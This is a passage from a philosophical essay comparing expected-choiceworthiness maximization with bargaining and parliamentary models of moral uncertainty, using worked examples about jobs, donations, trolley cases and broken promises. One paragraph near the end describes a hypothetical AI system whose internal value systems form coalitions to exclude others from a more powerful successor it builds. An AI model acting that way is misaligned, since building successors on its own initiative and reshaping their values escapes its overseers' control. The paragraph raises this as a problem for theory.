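But MEC only gives deception a large but finite penalty. If the constraint theory scored the dishonest job at −10 instead of −100, that job would total 6 and MEC would recommend it. MEC would do the same for any score above −11, or at the original −100 once credence in the permissive theory passes about 97%. A constraint would rule out the dishonest job in all these cases.

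The verdict also depends on the exchange rate between the two theories' scales. Dividing all the constraint theory's scores by ten would preserve its ranking of options and gambles, but MEC would then choose the dishonest job. MEC chooses the honest job only if a point on the constraint theory's scale is worth at least 0.12 points on the permissive theory's.

### Finding an exchange rate

It is hard to say where such a figure could come from. MacAskill and colleagues illustrate the problem by comparing utilitarianism with prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off. On both views, saving two identical lives is twice as good as saving one, so we might try to use the value of a saved life as a common unit.

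Suppose a drug would give someone nine more years. For a utilitarian this is worth 9, however long the person has already lived. For a prioritarian who values a life at the square root of its length, it is worth 1 if the person is 16 (√25 − √16) but only about 0.54 if they are 64 (√73 − √64). The supposed common unit therefore isn't constant, since one prioritarian point equals 9 utilitarian points in the first case and about 17 in the second.

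MacAskill and colleagues nevertheless believe that theories are often comparable, because their scores refer to amounts on a single universal scale of choiceworthiness. On this view, a theory that forbids deception and a version with ten times as much at stake are separate theories, and the decision-maker has to divide their credence between them. Intuitions about cases and theoretical arguments would guide the division, as they do elsewhere in ethics. Kaczmarek and colleagues find it hard to believe that a universal scale covers some pairs of theories, such as absolutist deontology, which only permits or prohibits acts, and scalar utilitarianism, which only ranks outcomes as better or worse.

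If two theories can't be compared, the decision-maker can set the exchange rate between them by a rule. Newberry and Ord point out that maximizing expected choiceworthiness resembles a parliament in which delegates honestly score every option, make no deals and choose the option with the highest total score. A rule for setting the exchange rate then limits the scores each delegate can give.

The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed treating each theory's best option as equally good and its worst as equally bad. MacAskill and colleagues argue that a better way to give theories an equal say is to equalize the variance, which is the average squared distance of a theory's scores from their mean. Lockhart's rule favours theories that divide nearly all acts into two groups, right and wrong. Someone might have 99% credence in a utilitarianism whose scores run from 10 billion lives of agony to 10 billion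 lives saved, and 1% in an absolute ban on lying. If we equalized the ranges over all possible decisions, this person could hardly ever lie, even to a murderer at the door to save their family.

Applying both rules to the three job options gives the following totals.

| Scale | Dishonest job | Honest job | Staying put |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores at face value | −12 | 5.8 | 0 |
| Equal ranges | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.20 |
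| Equal variances | 1.49 | 1.34 | 0 |

Both rules reverse MEC's verdict. They give the theories equal influence by shrinking the constraint theory's −100, which then becomes too small to outweigh the permissive theory's extra 3 points. The table equalizes the theories over these three options only. If a decision-maker equalized them over all possible decisions, this decision could still be unusually important under one theory, so the honest job might win again.

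Rules like these can also make the choice depend on an option that nobody would pick. In a case from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, a grant-maker called Abdullah has credence in two kinds of utilitarianism, one that counts all sentient creatures and one that counts only humans.

| Proposal | All species | Humans only |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers | 10 | 10 |
| Promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease | 15 | 9 |
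| Injecting rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

Suppose Abdullah has equal credence in both theories and equalizes their ranges. Without the rat experiments, both ranges are 10, and eradicating the disease wins with 12, against 10 each for the cash transfers and the vegan leaflets. Adding the experiments increases the first theory's range to 70, so each of its points counts for a seventh as much. The cash transfers now beat the disease programme by about 5.7 to 5.6, so an application that Abdullah would reject at once has changed which of the others gets the grant.

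Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that bargaining has the same problem if the worst available scores determine the disagreement point. In both cases, one remedy is to consider only options for which no alternative is better by one theory without being worse by another. This removes the rat experiments, but in the job example it removes staying put and leaves only two options. Equalizing the ranges over two options selects the one preferred by the theory with more credence, which is again the dishonest job.

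### Tiny credences and enormous stakes

Taking the scores at face value protects the constraint theory, but it would also protect far less plausible ones. Suppose an acquisition scores +10,000 under a theory with 1% credence and −50 under a theory with 99% credence. The expected gain is 100 and the expected loss is 49.5, so MEC recommends the acquisition. If both signs were reversed, MEC would recommend against it.

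Philosophers call it fanaticism when a theory that someone thinks is very unlikely determines what they should do because the stakes would be enormous if it were true. Fanaticism could require someone to spend their life making money for a cause they think is almost certainly worthless, or to turn down a raise because there is a tiny chance that being wealthy is gravely wrong.

*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) formally defines the problem of fanaticism and proves that MEC has it in an extreme form. Whatever theories and options the decision-maker starts with, we can add theories with an arbitrarily small total credence that determine MEC's ranking of the options.

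In their example, a firefighting robot can attend to only one of two rooms. One contains a person who will die without help, and the other has a 50% chance of containing four people. A utilitarian theory with 99% credence favours the second room by one point, and a deontological theory with 1% credence favours the first by 9,000. MEC sends the robot to the first room.

Szabo and colleagues offer alternatives that limit or avoid fanaticism. One averages each option's scores after discarding the most extreme ones, up to a chosen share of the credence at each end. Another ranks options by their median score, weighted by credence. The median is completely immune to fanaticism by their definition, but any theory with more than 50% credence then determines the ranking, however much is at stake according to the others. In the job example, the median rule selects the dishonest job. It can also differ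 from MEC and the parliament where those two agree. If a theory with 60% credence gives the same score with or without an acquisition, and one with 40% credence gives a much higher score with it, the acquisition doesn't change the median.

MacAskill and colleagues mainly reply that fanaticism isn't special to moral uncertainty. A small chance of an infinitely good heaven causes the same trouble for ordinary expected utility theory, and they expect the best solution there to work for moral uncertainty too. This seems a fair defence of the analogy between moral and empirical uncertainty, but it doesn't help someone who has to decide before anyone has found a solution.

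They also concede that infinite scores would create a worse problem for MEC than fanaticism. For any option, a decision-maker will have at least a little credence in a theory on which it is infinitely wrong and in another on which it is infinitely right. The option's expected choiceworthiness is then undefined, so MEC can't recommend anything. The overlap proof also fails because it relies on sums, although one could still adopt Dominance as a separate principle. MacAskill and colleagues suggest that absolutist theories might only rank options, and for that case they propose the Borda rule, a voting method that gives each option points according to its position in each theory's ranking.

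Bargaining offers some protection, because delegates gain nothing by inflating their theory's scores and every delegate has to accept the outcome. If the disagreement point is making no acquisition, the 1% theory's delegates can't force through an acquisition that counts as a loss of 50 under the 99% theory.

But the requirement that protects the 99% theory also lets the 1% theory block acquisitions, and in this respect bargaining is far more fanatical than MEC. If the 99% theory stands to gain 50 from an acquisition, the 1% theory would have to lose more than 4,950 to block it under MEC. Under Nash bargaining, a loss of one point would be enough, unless the 99% theory could offer something in return.

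Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that the Nash solution can also favour acquisition because of a theory with very little credence. Suppose that staying put scores 0 on both theories, acquisition scores −50 on the 99% theory and 10,000 on the 1% theory, and failure to agree scores −10,000 on the 99% theory and −1 on the 1% theory. Failure to agree is then much worse than acquisition on the 99% theory, but only slightly worse than staying put on the 1% theory. The Nash solution is to acquire the resources for certain.

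Newberry and Ord's parliament avoids fanaticism by tying power to the number of delegates, but they admit that its preferences between pairs of options can form a cycle. Suppose three theories are equally probable and the options are training, investing and taking a better-paid job. One theory ranks them in that order, another ranks investing first, then the job, then training, and the last ranks the job first, then training, then investing. Two-thirds of the delegates then prefer training to investing, two-thirds prefer investing to the job, and two-thirds prefer the job to training. Newberry and Ord think some drawback of this kind is nearly unavoidable for any approach that rules out fanaticism. MEC avoids these cycles if its exchange rates stay fixed, though MacAskill and colleagues accept that their own account can produce them when it equalizes theories separately for each decision.

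### Spending the proceeds

Even when both methods favour acquisition, they can disagree about what to do next. In Torn Up, the choice between deworming pills and soup kitchens, Kaczmarek and colleagues suppose that Jane has 60% credence in a theory on which a dollar for deworming does five times as much good as a dollar for soup kitchens, and 40% in a theory on which the reverse is true. If she spends *d*% of her money on deworming, the two theories score the result as follows:

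deworming theory: 5d + (100 − d) = 100 + 4d

soup kitchen theory: d + 5(100 − d) = 500 − 4d

Her expected choiceworthiness is therefore 0.6 × (100 + 4d) + 0.4 × (500 − 4d) = 260 + 0.8d. This is highest when *d* is 100, so under MEC Jane should give everything to deworming. In the bargaining model that Kaczmarek and colleagues defend, the deworming delegate controls 60% of the money and the soup kitchen delegate controls 40%. Neither can offer the other a better deal, so Jane splits her savings 60 to 40.

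Now let Jane double her savings first, and suppose that she and her delegates care equally about later spending.

| Use of the money | Deworming theory | Soup kitchen theory | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's savings, split 60 to 40 | 340 | 260 | 308 |
| Today's savings, all to deworming | 500 | 100 | 340 |
| Doubled savings, split 60 to 40 | 680 | 520 | 616 |
| Doubled savings, all to deworming | 1,000 | 200 | 680 |

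Both methods recommend waiting, because it doubles each delegate's score whether Jane keeps the split fixed or follows MEC throughout. But the soup kitchen delegate scores 260 from today's split and only 200 if Jane doubles her savings and then follows MEC. The value of acquiring resources to this delegate therefore depends on how Jane will spend them, and the delegate should vote against waiting if they expect her to switch to MEC in the meantime.

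MEC also makes the later spending very sensitive to small changes in credence. If Jane's credence in the deworming theory falls from 51% to 49% while her savings grow, she should switch the entire fund from deworming to soup kitchens, whereas under proportional bargaining she would move 2% of it.

MEC doesn't always recommend giving everything to one cause. It would recommend a split of exactly 60 to 40 if both theories used the same scale and, according to each theory, the value of spending on its own cause were logarithmic and spending on the other cause had no value. But this result depends on how quickly returns diminish, and they probably don't diminish much over a sum as small as Jane's savings.

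Many donors feel that they should split their money, and Kaczmarek and colleagues count this in favour of bargaining. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt are less convinced, because although the Nash solution can justify a split, by their account it ranks a 60 to 40 split no higher than a lottery that gives the whole fund to deworming with probability 60% and to soup kitchens otherwise. They doubt that people who like splitting would be equally happy with the lottery. If they are right, the Nash solution recommends the split but doesn't reflect what these people like about it.

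### Which method do its authors prefer?

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt compare Nash bargaining with a version of maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC) that sets exchange rates between theories by a rule, because neither needs a prior common scale. In the 2019 draft, they tentatively conclude that bargaining is inferior to at least one such version of MEC. Their main reasons are bargaining's odd attitude to risk and the small-worlds problem, in which its result depends on how many decisions the delegates consider together. They think a defender of bargaining should appeal to its resistance to fanaticism. In the abstract of the 2023 working paper, released by the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, they still tentatively prefer MEC.

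The version published in the *Journal of Moral Philosophy* in 2024 keeps the objections, but Greaves and Cotton-Barratt no longer think these settle which of the two is superior, which they now call an open question.

Kaczmarek and colleagues replied in 2025 that the analogy with ordinary uncertainty, the main argument for MEC, is weaker than it looks. A gambler can measure every possible result in dollars, but a morally uncertain person may have no common unit. Kaczmarek and colleagues also think that such a person should look for the best compromise between theories rather than the best bet, and they quote an earlier paper in which MacAskill describes the problem that way.

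That is a reason to consider bargaining, but hardly a decisive one. Someone who thinks of moral uncertainty as a bet on the truth will not mind that MEC leaves the soup kitchen theory with so little, because a bet doesn't have to be spread fairly across the options.

The reply is more effective against the complaint about lotteries. In its model, the delegates start with shares of Jane's money and would spend them separately if they failed to agree. A lottery over the whole fund would give each delegate the same expected score as the split, so neither has a reason to propose one. Jane therefore divides her money because of the disagreement point, which differs from all those Greaves and Cotton-Barratt considered, and applying the Nash formula does not change the division.

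## What happens if the delegates fail to agree

The Nash solution measures every proposal against the disagreement point, which is the outcome if the delegates fail to agree. Changing that outcome can therefore reverse the verdict on an acquisition even if the theories, credences and options stay the same. It also changes a delegate's leverage. Refusing to agree gives a delegate a lot of leverage if the status quo then continues, but almost none if the alternative is a lottery that the other side will probably win.

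Philosophers have to choose the disagreement point themselves, because imaginary delegates have no real fallback, unlike a union and a company whose pay talks might end in a strike.

### The candidates

The choice between the dishonest job, the honest job and staying put shows how much the result depends on what happens if the delegates fail to agree. Under the permissive theory, which has 80% credence, the options score 10, 7 and 0. Under the constraint theory, which has 20%, they score −100, 1 and 0.

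If failure means doing nothing, the disagreement point is 0 for both theories.

Another candidate combines the worst score each theory gives to any available option, here 0 and −100. No single option has both scores, so this point is a hypothetical outcome that the decision-maker could not choose.

A narrower version is limited to Pareto-optimal options, meaning those for which no alternative is better for one theory without being worse for another. This excludes staying put, because both theories rank the honest job above it. The worst remaining scores are 7 and −100.

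Under the random dictator, there is an 80% chance that the permissive delegate chooses the dishonest job and a 20% chance that the constraint delegate chooses the honest one. The expected score is 9.4 for the permissive delegate and −79.8 for the constraint delegate.

Kaczmarek and colleagues propose a different arrangement called Moral Marketplace Theory. Each delegate owns a share of the decision-maker's resources in proportion to the credence in its theory, and spends that share if the delegates make no deal. For choices that the decision-maker can't divide, the delegates own lottery tickets instead. In a single decision like this one, the tickets give the same disagreement point as the random dictator.

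### The three job options with a lottery

Suppose the delegates can agree on a lottery that picks the dishonest job with probability *q* and the honest job otherwise. The lottery would never include staying put, since both delegates prefer the honest job to staying put. The expected scores are 7 + 3*q* for the permissive theory and 1 − 101*q* for the constraint theory.

Take the worst results overall as the disagreement point. The permissive theory gains 7 + 3q over its worst score of 0. The constraint theory gains 1 − 101q + 100 over its worst score of −100, which simplifies to 101(1 − q). The credence-weighted Nash solution therefore maximizes

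(7 + 3q)^0.8 × (101(1 − q))^0.2

The same *q* maximizes the logarithm of this product, which is easier to work with:

0.8 ln(7 + 3q) + 0.2 ln(1 − q) + 0.2 ln 101

As *q* rises, the first term grows at a rate of 2.4 / (7 + 3q) and the second shrinks at a rate of 0.2 / (1 − q). At the maximum, these rates are equal:

2.4(1 − q) = 0.2(7 + 3q)

2.4 − 2.4q = 1.4 + 0.6q

q = 1/3

So the decision-maker has a one-in-three chance of taking the dishonest job. The same method gives very different answers for the other disagreement points.

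| Disagreement point | Permissive theory's score | Constraint theory's score | Chance of the dishonest job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst results overall | 0 | −100 | 1/3 |
| Worst Pareto-optimal results | 7 | −100 | 0.8 |
| Random dictator | 9.4 | −79.8 | 0.8 |

If failure means doing nothing, the constraint delegate will accept at most a 1 in 101 chance of the dishonest job, because their theory ranks doing nothing above any higher chance. The chance under the Nash solution is lower than this limit, because even a chance of half a percent would increase the permissive theory's gain by about 0.2% while cutting the constraint theory's gain roughly in half.

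If the disagreement point is each theory's worst Pareto-optimal result, the permissive delegate is sure of at least 7 and bargains only over the last 3 points. The delegates' gains are 3*q* and 101(1 − *q*), and the weighted product of these gains is largest when *q* equals the credence in the permissive theory. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove more generally that when two theories disagree about two options, and the disagreement point combines their worst scores, the Nash solution is the same as the random dictator's.

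If the random dictator is the disagreement point, the delegates have nothing to negotiate, because any shift towards the honest job would be worse for the permissive theory and any shift away from it would be worse for the constraint theory.

Someone who dislikes choosing a job by chance could take whichever job the lottery makes more likely. This would be the honest job under the first two disagreement points and the dishonest one under the last two.

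### Why the −100 hardly matters

The strength of the constraint theory's objection does not change the best *q*, because the −100 appears only in the factor of 101, which multiplies the product equally for every value of *q*. Scoring the dishonest job at −1,000,000 or −0.1 would change the factor to 1,000,001 or 1.1, but the best *q* would still be 1/3. When the dishonest job is the constraint theory's worst option, lowering its score also lowers the point from which the formula measures that theory's gains.

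The score matters more if failure means doing nothing, though only within a small range. With a score of −0.1, the Nash solution would give the dishonest job a 26% chance. With any score below about −0.71, the chance is zero, so −1 and −100 have the same effect.

Under the other disagreement points, credence matters much more than the size of the objection. If failure leads to the worst results overall, the constraint delegate can rule out the dishonest job when their theory has at least 30% credence. At 5% credence, the chance of the dishonest job is 83%. If failure leads to a random dictator, the delegate needs at least 70% credence to rule out the job, and the chance of it at 5% credence is 95%. But if failure means doing nothing, a constraint theory with one-in-a-million credence could still keep the chance below 1%.

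Options that nobody would choose can also change what the delegates agree to. Suppose the decision-maker could also quit work and gamble away their savings, which scores −5 on the permissive theory and 0 on the constraint theory. This lowers the permissive theory's worst result from 0 to −5. The chance of the dishonest job then falls from a third to zero, because the permissive delegate now has more to lose if the talks fail.

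Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest calculating the worst results from Pareto-optimal options only, which prevents this. But doing so also excludes staying put, a far more relevant option than gambling away one's savings, and raises the chance of the dishonest job to 80%.

This remedy is also unstable, because a slightly lower score for the honest job can make the dishonest job much less likely. If the honest job scored −1 on the constraint theory instead of 1, staying put would score highest on that theory and so would be Pareto-optimal. The disagreement point would then move back to 0 and −100, and the chance of the dishonest job would drop from 80% to a third.

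### Acquiring resources with one's own share

Under Moral Marketplace Theory, many acquisitions don't need a vote. The peat bog delegate can invest their half of the budget while the blindness delegate spends the other half on eye operations.

A delegate's consent also matters less when they dislike how another delegate plans to make money. Suppose the decision-maker has £100,000 to invest. One fund returns 10% a year by misleading its customers, and an honest fund returns 7%. The permissive delegate can put their £80,000 in the misleading fund without the constraint delegate's consent. Switching to the honest fund would cost the permissive delegate £2,400 a year, so the constraint delegate could offer to pay them slightly more than that to switch, out of their own £20,000.

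If failing to agree meant leaving the money uninvested, the permissive delegate would need the constraint delegate's consent to invest it and might have to pay for that consent. The disagreement point therefore determines who has to compensate whom. *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* (Lloyd, 2022) compares this with gossip. Someone who knows an embarrassing story about you, and may legally tell it, can sell you their silence in a nondisclosure agreement. You have to pay because they start with the right to tell the story.

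Lloyd, one of the three philosophers behind Moral Marketplace Theory, stresses that delegates care how the others use their shares as well as how they use their own. Two delegates will make a contract when spending separately would defeat both their aims, as with Jane's fertility and contraception programmes. They may also want one if one theory's investment damages something the other values. Otherwise, each can acquire resources alone.

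A delegate may also have no preference about what happens to their share. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe a delegate who is indifferent between buying a car and donating the money, and they count either choice as appropriate. By the same reasoning, if Kira's No Pork delegate had no use for their share of her savings, Kira could either invest it or spend it.

Lloyd extends ownership to working time. In one example, Kathleen is choosing a career and deciding where to donate. One of her theories favours giving to global health charities, while the other favours doing climate research herself. Each delegate owns part of her savings and part of her working life. If she can combine two jobs, the health delegate might sell some working hours to the climate delegate for money to donate.

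Now suppose that climate research is available only as a full-time career. Suppose also that Kathleen has 70% credence in the health theory and £100,000 beyond what she needs to live on. Over her career, she could earn £1 million from research or £2.5 million from software. To make her a researcher, the climate delegate has to buy all the health delegate's hours, and can offer at most £1.03 million (their £30,000 share of her savings plus all her research earnings). The health delegate would refuse, because those hours would earn £1.75 million in software. Since neither delegate can afford to buy the other out, they agree to acquire resources by having Kathleen work in software, and she gives 70% of the money to global health and 30% to climate charities.

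### Lottery tickets and the trolley

Some choices can't be divided even in this way. For these, Lloyd proposes giving each theory a stretch of the line between 0 and 1, with a length equal to its credence, and then drawing a number at random. The delegate who owns the part of the line containing that number makes the decision. Before the draw, delegates can trade parts of the line or promise to act in certain ways if they win.

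If there are several indivisible units of a resource, Lloyd holds a separate draw for each. With ten units, a theory with 60% credence has about a 17% chance of getting fewer than five. With 1,000 units, it will almost certainly get between 55% and 65% of them. As the units become smaller, the lottery approaches a proportional split, whereas a single draw for everything would leave one theory with nothing.

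The trolley case is much harsher because there is only one act to decide on. The decision-maker has 10% credence in the theory that requires pushing George and 90% in the theory that forbids it. No contract would please both delegates, so they make none, and the lottery leaves a 10% chance that the decision-maker pushes George.

Newberry and Ord would object that whether someone may kill George shouldn't depend on a random draw. Pushing him also seems inappropriate even when the 10% ticket wins, since the decision-maker still thinks it is probably gravely wrong.

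Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest following the lottery's most probable outcome instead, which would spare George. They argue that this isn't an arbitrary fix, because a theory of moral uncertainty is supposed to recommend a definite course of action. The delegates still bargain as though the lottery will decide, much as Newberry and Ord's delegates do.

But this version protects George only because the theory that forbids the push has more credence. If the credences were reversed, the decision-maker would push him. If failure to agree meant doing nothing, the delegate who objects could prevent the push as long as their theory had any credence above zero.

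The dishonest job resembles the reversed trolley case because the theory opposed to it has only 20% credence. Drawing a ticket would give an 80% chance of taking the job, and following the most probable outcome would make taking it certain.

The constraint delegate does slightly better if the honest job scores −1. They would then use a winning ticket to stay put, which would give the permissive theory 7 points less than the honest job would. The constraint delegate can offer to choose the honest job if they win, if the permissive delegate agrees to choose it in some of the cases where they win. With the credence-weighted product, this deal lowers the chance of the dishonest job from 80% to about 71%. Kaczmarek and colleagues use an unweighted product, so credence affects the result only through the tickets. The deal then lowers the chance to about 57%, which still leaves the dishonest job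 as the most probable outcome.

### Justifying a disagreement point

Since the bargaining is metaphorical, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest choosing whichever disagreement point gives satisfactory results. This is reasonable if people can test the candidates on cases they agree about and then apply the best one to harder cases. But someone who thinks a 20% chance of wrongdoing should rule out the dishonest job will prefer a different point from someone who doesn't. Even the three philosophers behind Moral Marketplace Theory disagree about the trolley lottery. A disagreement point chosen for its verdicts can't do much to settle disputes about those verdicts, so it would help to have an independent reason for choosing it.

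The best independent reason for making inaction the fallback is that it is at least possible, since the decision-maker can decline both jobs. An acquisition that every theory ranks above declining them is an improvement on the present situation.

If the disagreement point is the present situation, the result depends on what that situation happens to be. Suppose the decision-maker already has the dishonest job, and doing nothing means keeping it. The disagreement point is then 10 for the permissive delegate and −100 for the other. The permissive delegate will accept no change, because every alternative scores less than 10. The chance of the dishonest job rises from 0 to 100%, although the credences, scores and options are the same as before. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also mention using the option that would be best apart from moral considerations as the disagreement point. For someone who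 cares mainly about salary, that would also be the dishonest job.

The random dictator avoids this by giving each theory a chance of deciding in proportion to its credence, regardless of the decision-maker's current job. It also gives minority theories some influence, which is partly why Newberry and Ord have their delegates expect a proportional lottery.

However, a lottery can be a poor way to settle a disagreement when one theory's delegates object more strongly than another's. In *Wheeling and dealing*, a post for the Happier Lives Institute, the philosopher Michael Plant considers someone with 40% credence in a view on which eating factory-farmed meat is seriously wrong, and 60% in a view on which they may eat either meat or salad. A lottery would give them a 60% chance of eating the meat, even though they would enjoy it only slightly more than the salad. Plant finds this unappealing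 because it ignores how much is at stake for each theory.

Lloyd makes a different objection, that the lottery also penalizes caution. Suppose a theory with 60% credence scores an outcome by the square root of the share of the money that goes to global health, while its rival scores it in proportion to the share that goes to climate charities. For the health delegate, a guaranteed 36% of the money is as good as a 60% chance of all of it, since √0.36 = 0.6. Because the delegate dislikes the gamble, they settle for about half the money rather than 60%. If the disagreement point is instead each theory's worst result, they get only about 43%. It is hard to see why a theory should get less money because its delegate dislikes gambling.

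Property-like shares solve this problem because the health delegate owns 60% of the money from the start. Lloyd argues for this approach by analogy with economics. Societies also have to divide limited resources among people who want incompatible things, and one way is to give each person a fair share and let them trade. Well-informed people trade only when both expect to gain.

One weakness of this argument is that the proportional split comes from the initial shares rather than from the bargaining. The model therefore gives no independent reason to think that 60% credence entitles a theory to 60% of the money. Still, shares seem the most natural starting point for money that delegates can spend separately, because they don't depend on what the decision-maker happens to be doing now and don't require a gamble.

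The analogy is less convincing when a theory objects to an act rather than to a use of money. If the dishonest job were available part-time, the permissive delegate could have the decision-maker deceive customers four days a week, leaving the constraint delegate in charge of the fifth. But a rule against deception applies to the whole week. In real markets, there are limits on what owners may do with their property, and Lloyd assumes in the gossip example that the story isn't defamatory. A moral marketplace would need similar limits before trading began, but the delegates already disagree about whether those limits should rule out deception.

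## Whether delegates bargain once or at every decision

The disagreement point shapes what delegates can demand in a single session, but acquiring resources and then using them takes at least two decisions. Jane invests her savings now and chooses in ten years how to give them away. If the parliament bargains afresh in ten years, some delegates can persuade the others to vote for investing by promising them a share of the later fund, and then vote against that share when Jane decides how to give the money away.

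The delegates could make one bargain that covers the rest of Jane's life, or bargain separately at every decision. This choice affects whether promises hold, and it can change the outcome even when the decisions are unrelated.

### Two Binary Choices

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine that Jenny faces two independent decisions. She must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to local homeless people or to work on preventing human extinction. She finds total utilitarianism and a common-sense theory equally plausible. The utilitarian delegate slightly prefers killing one to letting two die, but cares far more about where the money goes. The common-sense delegate slightly prefers helping the homeless, but cares far more about not killing anyone. The table gives the utilitarian delegate's score first.

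| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| **Prevent extinction** | 10 and −10 | 9 and 9 |
| **Help the homeless** | −9 and −9 | −10 and 10 |

If the delegates discuss the killing by itself, they have nothing to trade. With each theory's worst result as the disagreement point, the Nash solution is to toss a fair coin. The same is true if they discuss the money by itself. The two coin tosses give each delegate an average score of 0, and there is a one in four chance that Jenny kills someone and gives the money to the homeless, which both delegates score at −9.

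If the delegates discuss both decisions together, each can concede the issue they care less about. The Nash solution is then to let two die and fund the work on extinction, which gives each delegate a score of 9.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt object that bargaining has a small-worlds problem. Nobody can think through all the decisions of a lifetime at once, so a usable method has to work on smaller groups of decisions, and there is no obviously correct size for a group. They therefore want a method to give much the same answer however we divide up the decisions, and Nash bargaining doesn't.

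MEC leads Jenny to the compromise even if she considers each decision separately, provided the theories agree that the issues are separable. If she takes the theories' numbers at face value, letting two die beats killing one by 9 points in expected choiceworthiness, and preventing extinction beats helping the homeless by 9 points. But this relies on a fixed exchange rate between the theories. If she equalized their ranges separately for each decision, both decisions would be ties, and she would be no better off than the bargainers. Kaczmarek and colleagues mention that versions of MEC that rescale the theories also have a small-worlds problem.

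Ordinary voting has the same weakness. Newberry and Ord point out that a parliament that takes narrow decisions one at a time can end up with a sequence that every theory ranks below another available sequence. Suppose the delegates of three equally probable theories vote on three training courses. Each course is worth 5 points to one theory's delegates and −1 to each of the other two groups, because of the lost time. If the delegates vote on each course separately, every course loses by two votes to one, and every group scores 0. If the decision-maker took all three courses, each group would score 5 − 1 − 1 = 3.

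Skills are resources too, so this parliament has turned down a set of acquisitions that all its delegates want. It can also approve a set that they all oppose. If each course gave two groups a point each and took 5 points from the third, with a different group losing each time, all three courses would pass and every group would end up 3 points worse off.

### How much to include in one bargain

This problem shrinks as the delegates consider more decisions together, and it disappears if they settle everything at once. But then the bargain becomes unmanageable, because even twenty yes-or-no decisions can combine in more than a million ways, before we allow for anything the decision-maker might learn between them. Newberry and Ord consider convening the parliament only once in a lifetime, which would at least not be arbitrary. But they prefer to convene it for decisions where it seems appropriate,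 with significant moral stakes and fairly well-defined options.

They leave open when the parliament may repeal an earlier policy. This might not matter much for a decision about training courses, but it matters a great deal for an acquisition, because the delegates who agreed to wait are relying on the earlier policy.

Kaczmarek and colleagues think there is a principled way to choose the scope. A theory of moral uncertainty is supposed to help someone decide what to do, so the options should be the plans that person can decide on now. They call this decisionism. Jenny can decide now on any of the four combinations, so her delegates should bargain over all four, and they will choose to let two die and fund the work on extinction. She can't decide now on a complete plan for the rest of her life (unless she knows she is about to die), so the delegates don't have to consider one.

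This is a sensible answer to the charge of arbitrariness, but it makes the result depend on when Jenny learns about her options. If she learns of the $1 million the day after deciding whether to kill, her delegates can't include it in the first bargain, and a coin toss again decides whether she kills someone. Kaczmarek and colleagues also don't say exactly what counts as being able to decide on a plan.

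The more serious difficulty for acquisition is that people can abandon their plans. Jane can decide today to invest her savings and split them between deworming and soup kitchens in ten years, but by the same principle, when the ten years are up she will be able to give everything to deworming instead. Decisionism determines which plans the delegates may discuss, but they also need to know which plans Jane will stick to.

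### Promises that a later session could break

Suppose a decision-maker has 50% credence in each of two theories and a fund of 1. She can buy into a firm that will, over ten years, double whatever she invests. She expects that working with the other partners, who all hold the first theory, will lower her credence in the second to 20%. Both delegates value money in proportion to its amount and don't mind when they get it.

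| Plan | First delegate | Second delegate |
|---|---|---|
| Split the fund now | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Invest, then split 70 to 30 as promised | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Invest, then split by credence at the time | 1.6 | 0.4 |

Both delegates would rather invest the money and split it later as promised than spend it now. But when the split is due, the first delegate will have 80 of the 100 seats and will gain by breaking the promise. The second delegate can foresee this and so should refuse to invest, even though refusing leaves both delegates worse off.

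The political scientist James Fearon described the same predicament between states in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War destroys things the two sides could have shared, so there should usually be a settlement that both prefer to fighting. But a state that is growing stronger can't credibly promise not to use its strength later to demand better terms. Its declining rival may therefore attack while it still has a good chance of winning. A delegate who expects to lose seats has a similar reason to spend the money today.

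The first delegate could pay in advance. If the second delegate gets an amount *x* to spend now and the rest of the fund doubles, the second delegate ends up with

x + 0.2 × 2(1 − x) = 0.4 + 0.6x

This is at least 0.5 if *x* is at least a sixth. At exactly a sixth, the first delegate still gets about 1.33, so both should accept a slightly larger payment. But this solution takes money out of the acquisition, so the first delegate has nothing to pay with if the firm wants the whole fund or nothing. Kira has the same problem with her better-paid job, because she gets the salary only after she has taken the job.

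We could instead stipulate that the imaginary delegates always keep their promises, but this doesn't help much, because a real person has to carry out the promises. Ten years from now, the decision-maker will have to give 30% of her money to a cause favoured by a theory she finds only 20% probable, and the delegates can't make her do it. She would do better to put 30% of her stake in a trust before she joins the firm.

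Meeting often can also make promises more reliable, since the other delegates may punish a delegate who breaks one at the next session. Suppose Jane's two delegates have the same budget every year instead of a single sum. Each gets 3 a year while both fund malaria nets. A delegate who switches to their favourite programme gets 6.5 that year, but gets 0 in every later year if the other delegate never cooperates again. If each year counts for a fraction *δ* of the year before, keeping the deal is worth 3 / (1 − *δ*), which is at least 6.5 when *δ* is at least about 0.54.

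That works for a steady income, but much less well for a fund that builds up for ten years and then pays out all at once, because a delegate who cheats at the final division can't be punished in a later session.

A commenter in an online discussion of the parliament described a harsher case, which participants in two workshops in Boston had called ensemble stability and failed to solve. An AI system acts on several value systems that vote on what it does. It is about to build a more powerful successor, which could represent only some of those value systems. Every value system that would keep its place has a reason to vote for such a successor. If three value systems have equal votes, any two of them can each raise their share from a third to a half by leaving out the other.

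Unequal groups can be safer from exclusion if they think ahead. Say the three groups have 40, 35 and 25 votes, and a simple majority can exclude anyone. The groups with 35 and 25 votes could combine to exclude the group with 40. But the larger of the two would then have a majority of the remaining 60 votes and could exclude the smaller at the next opportunity, so the smaller should refuse to join the first exclusion. The smaller partner in any other pair has the same reason to refuse, so all three groups stay. This protection depends on there being another vote, and it disappears if everyone expects the successor to be the last one built. A unanimity rule would prevent exclusions directly, but it would give every delegate a veto.

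### Tom and Eve

If the problem is that later sessions can break promises, the obvious solution is to make the promises binding. Wei Dai (2014) shows what could result from this in *Is the potential astronomical waste in our universe too small to care about?*

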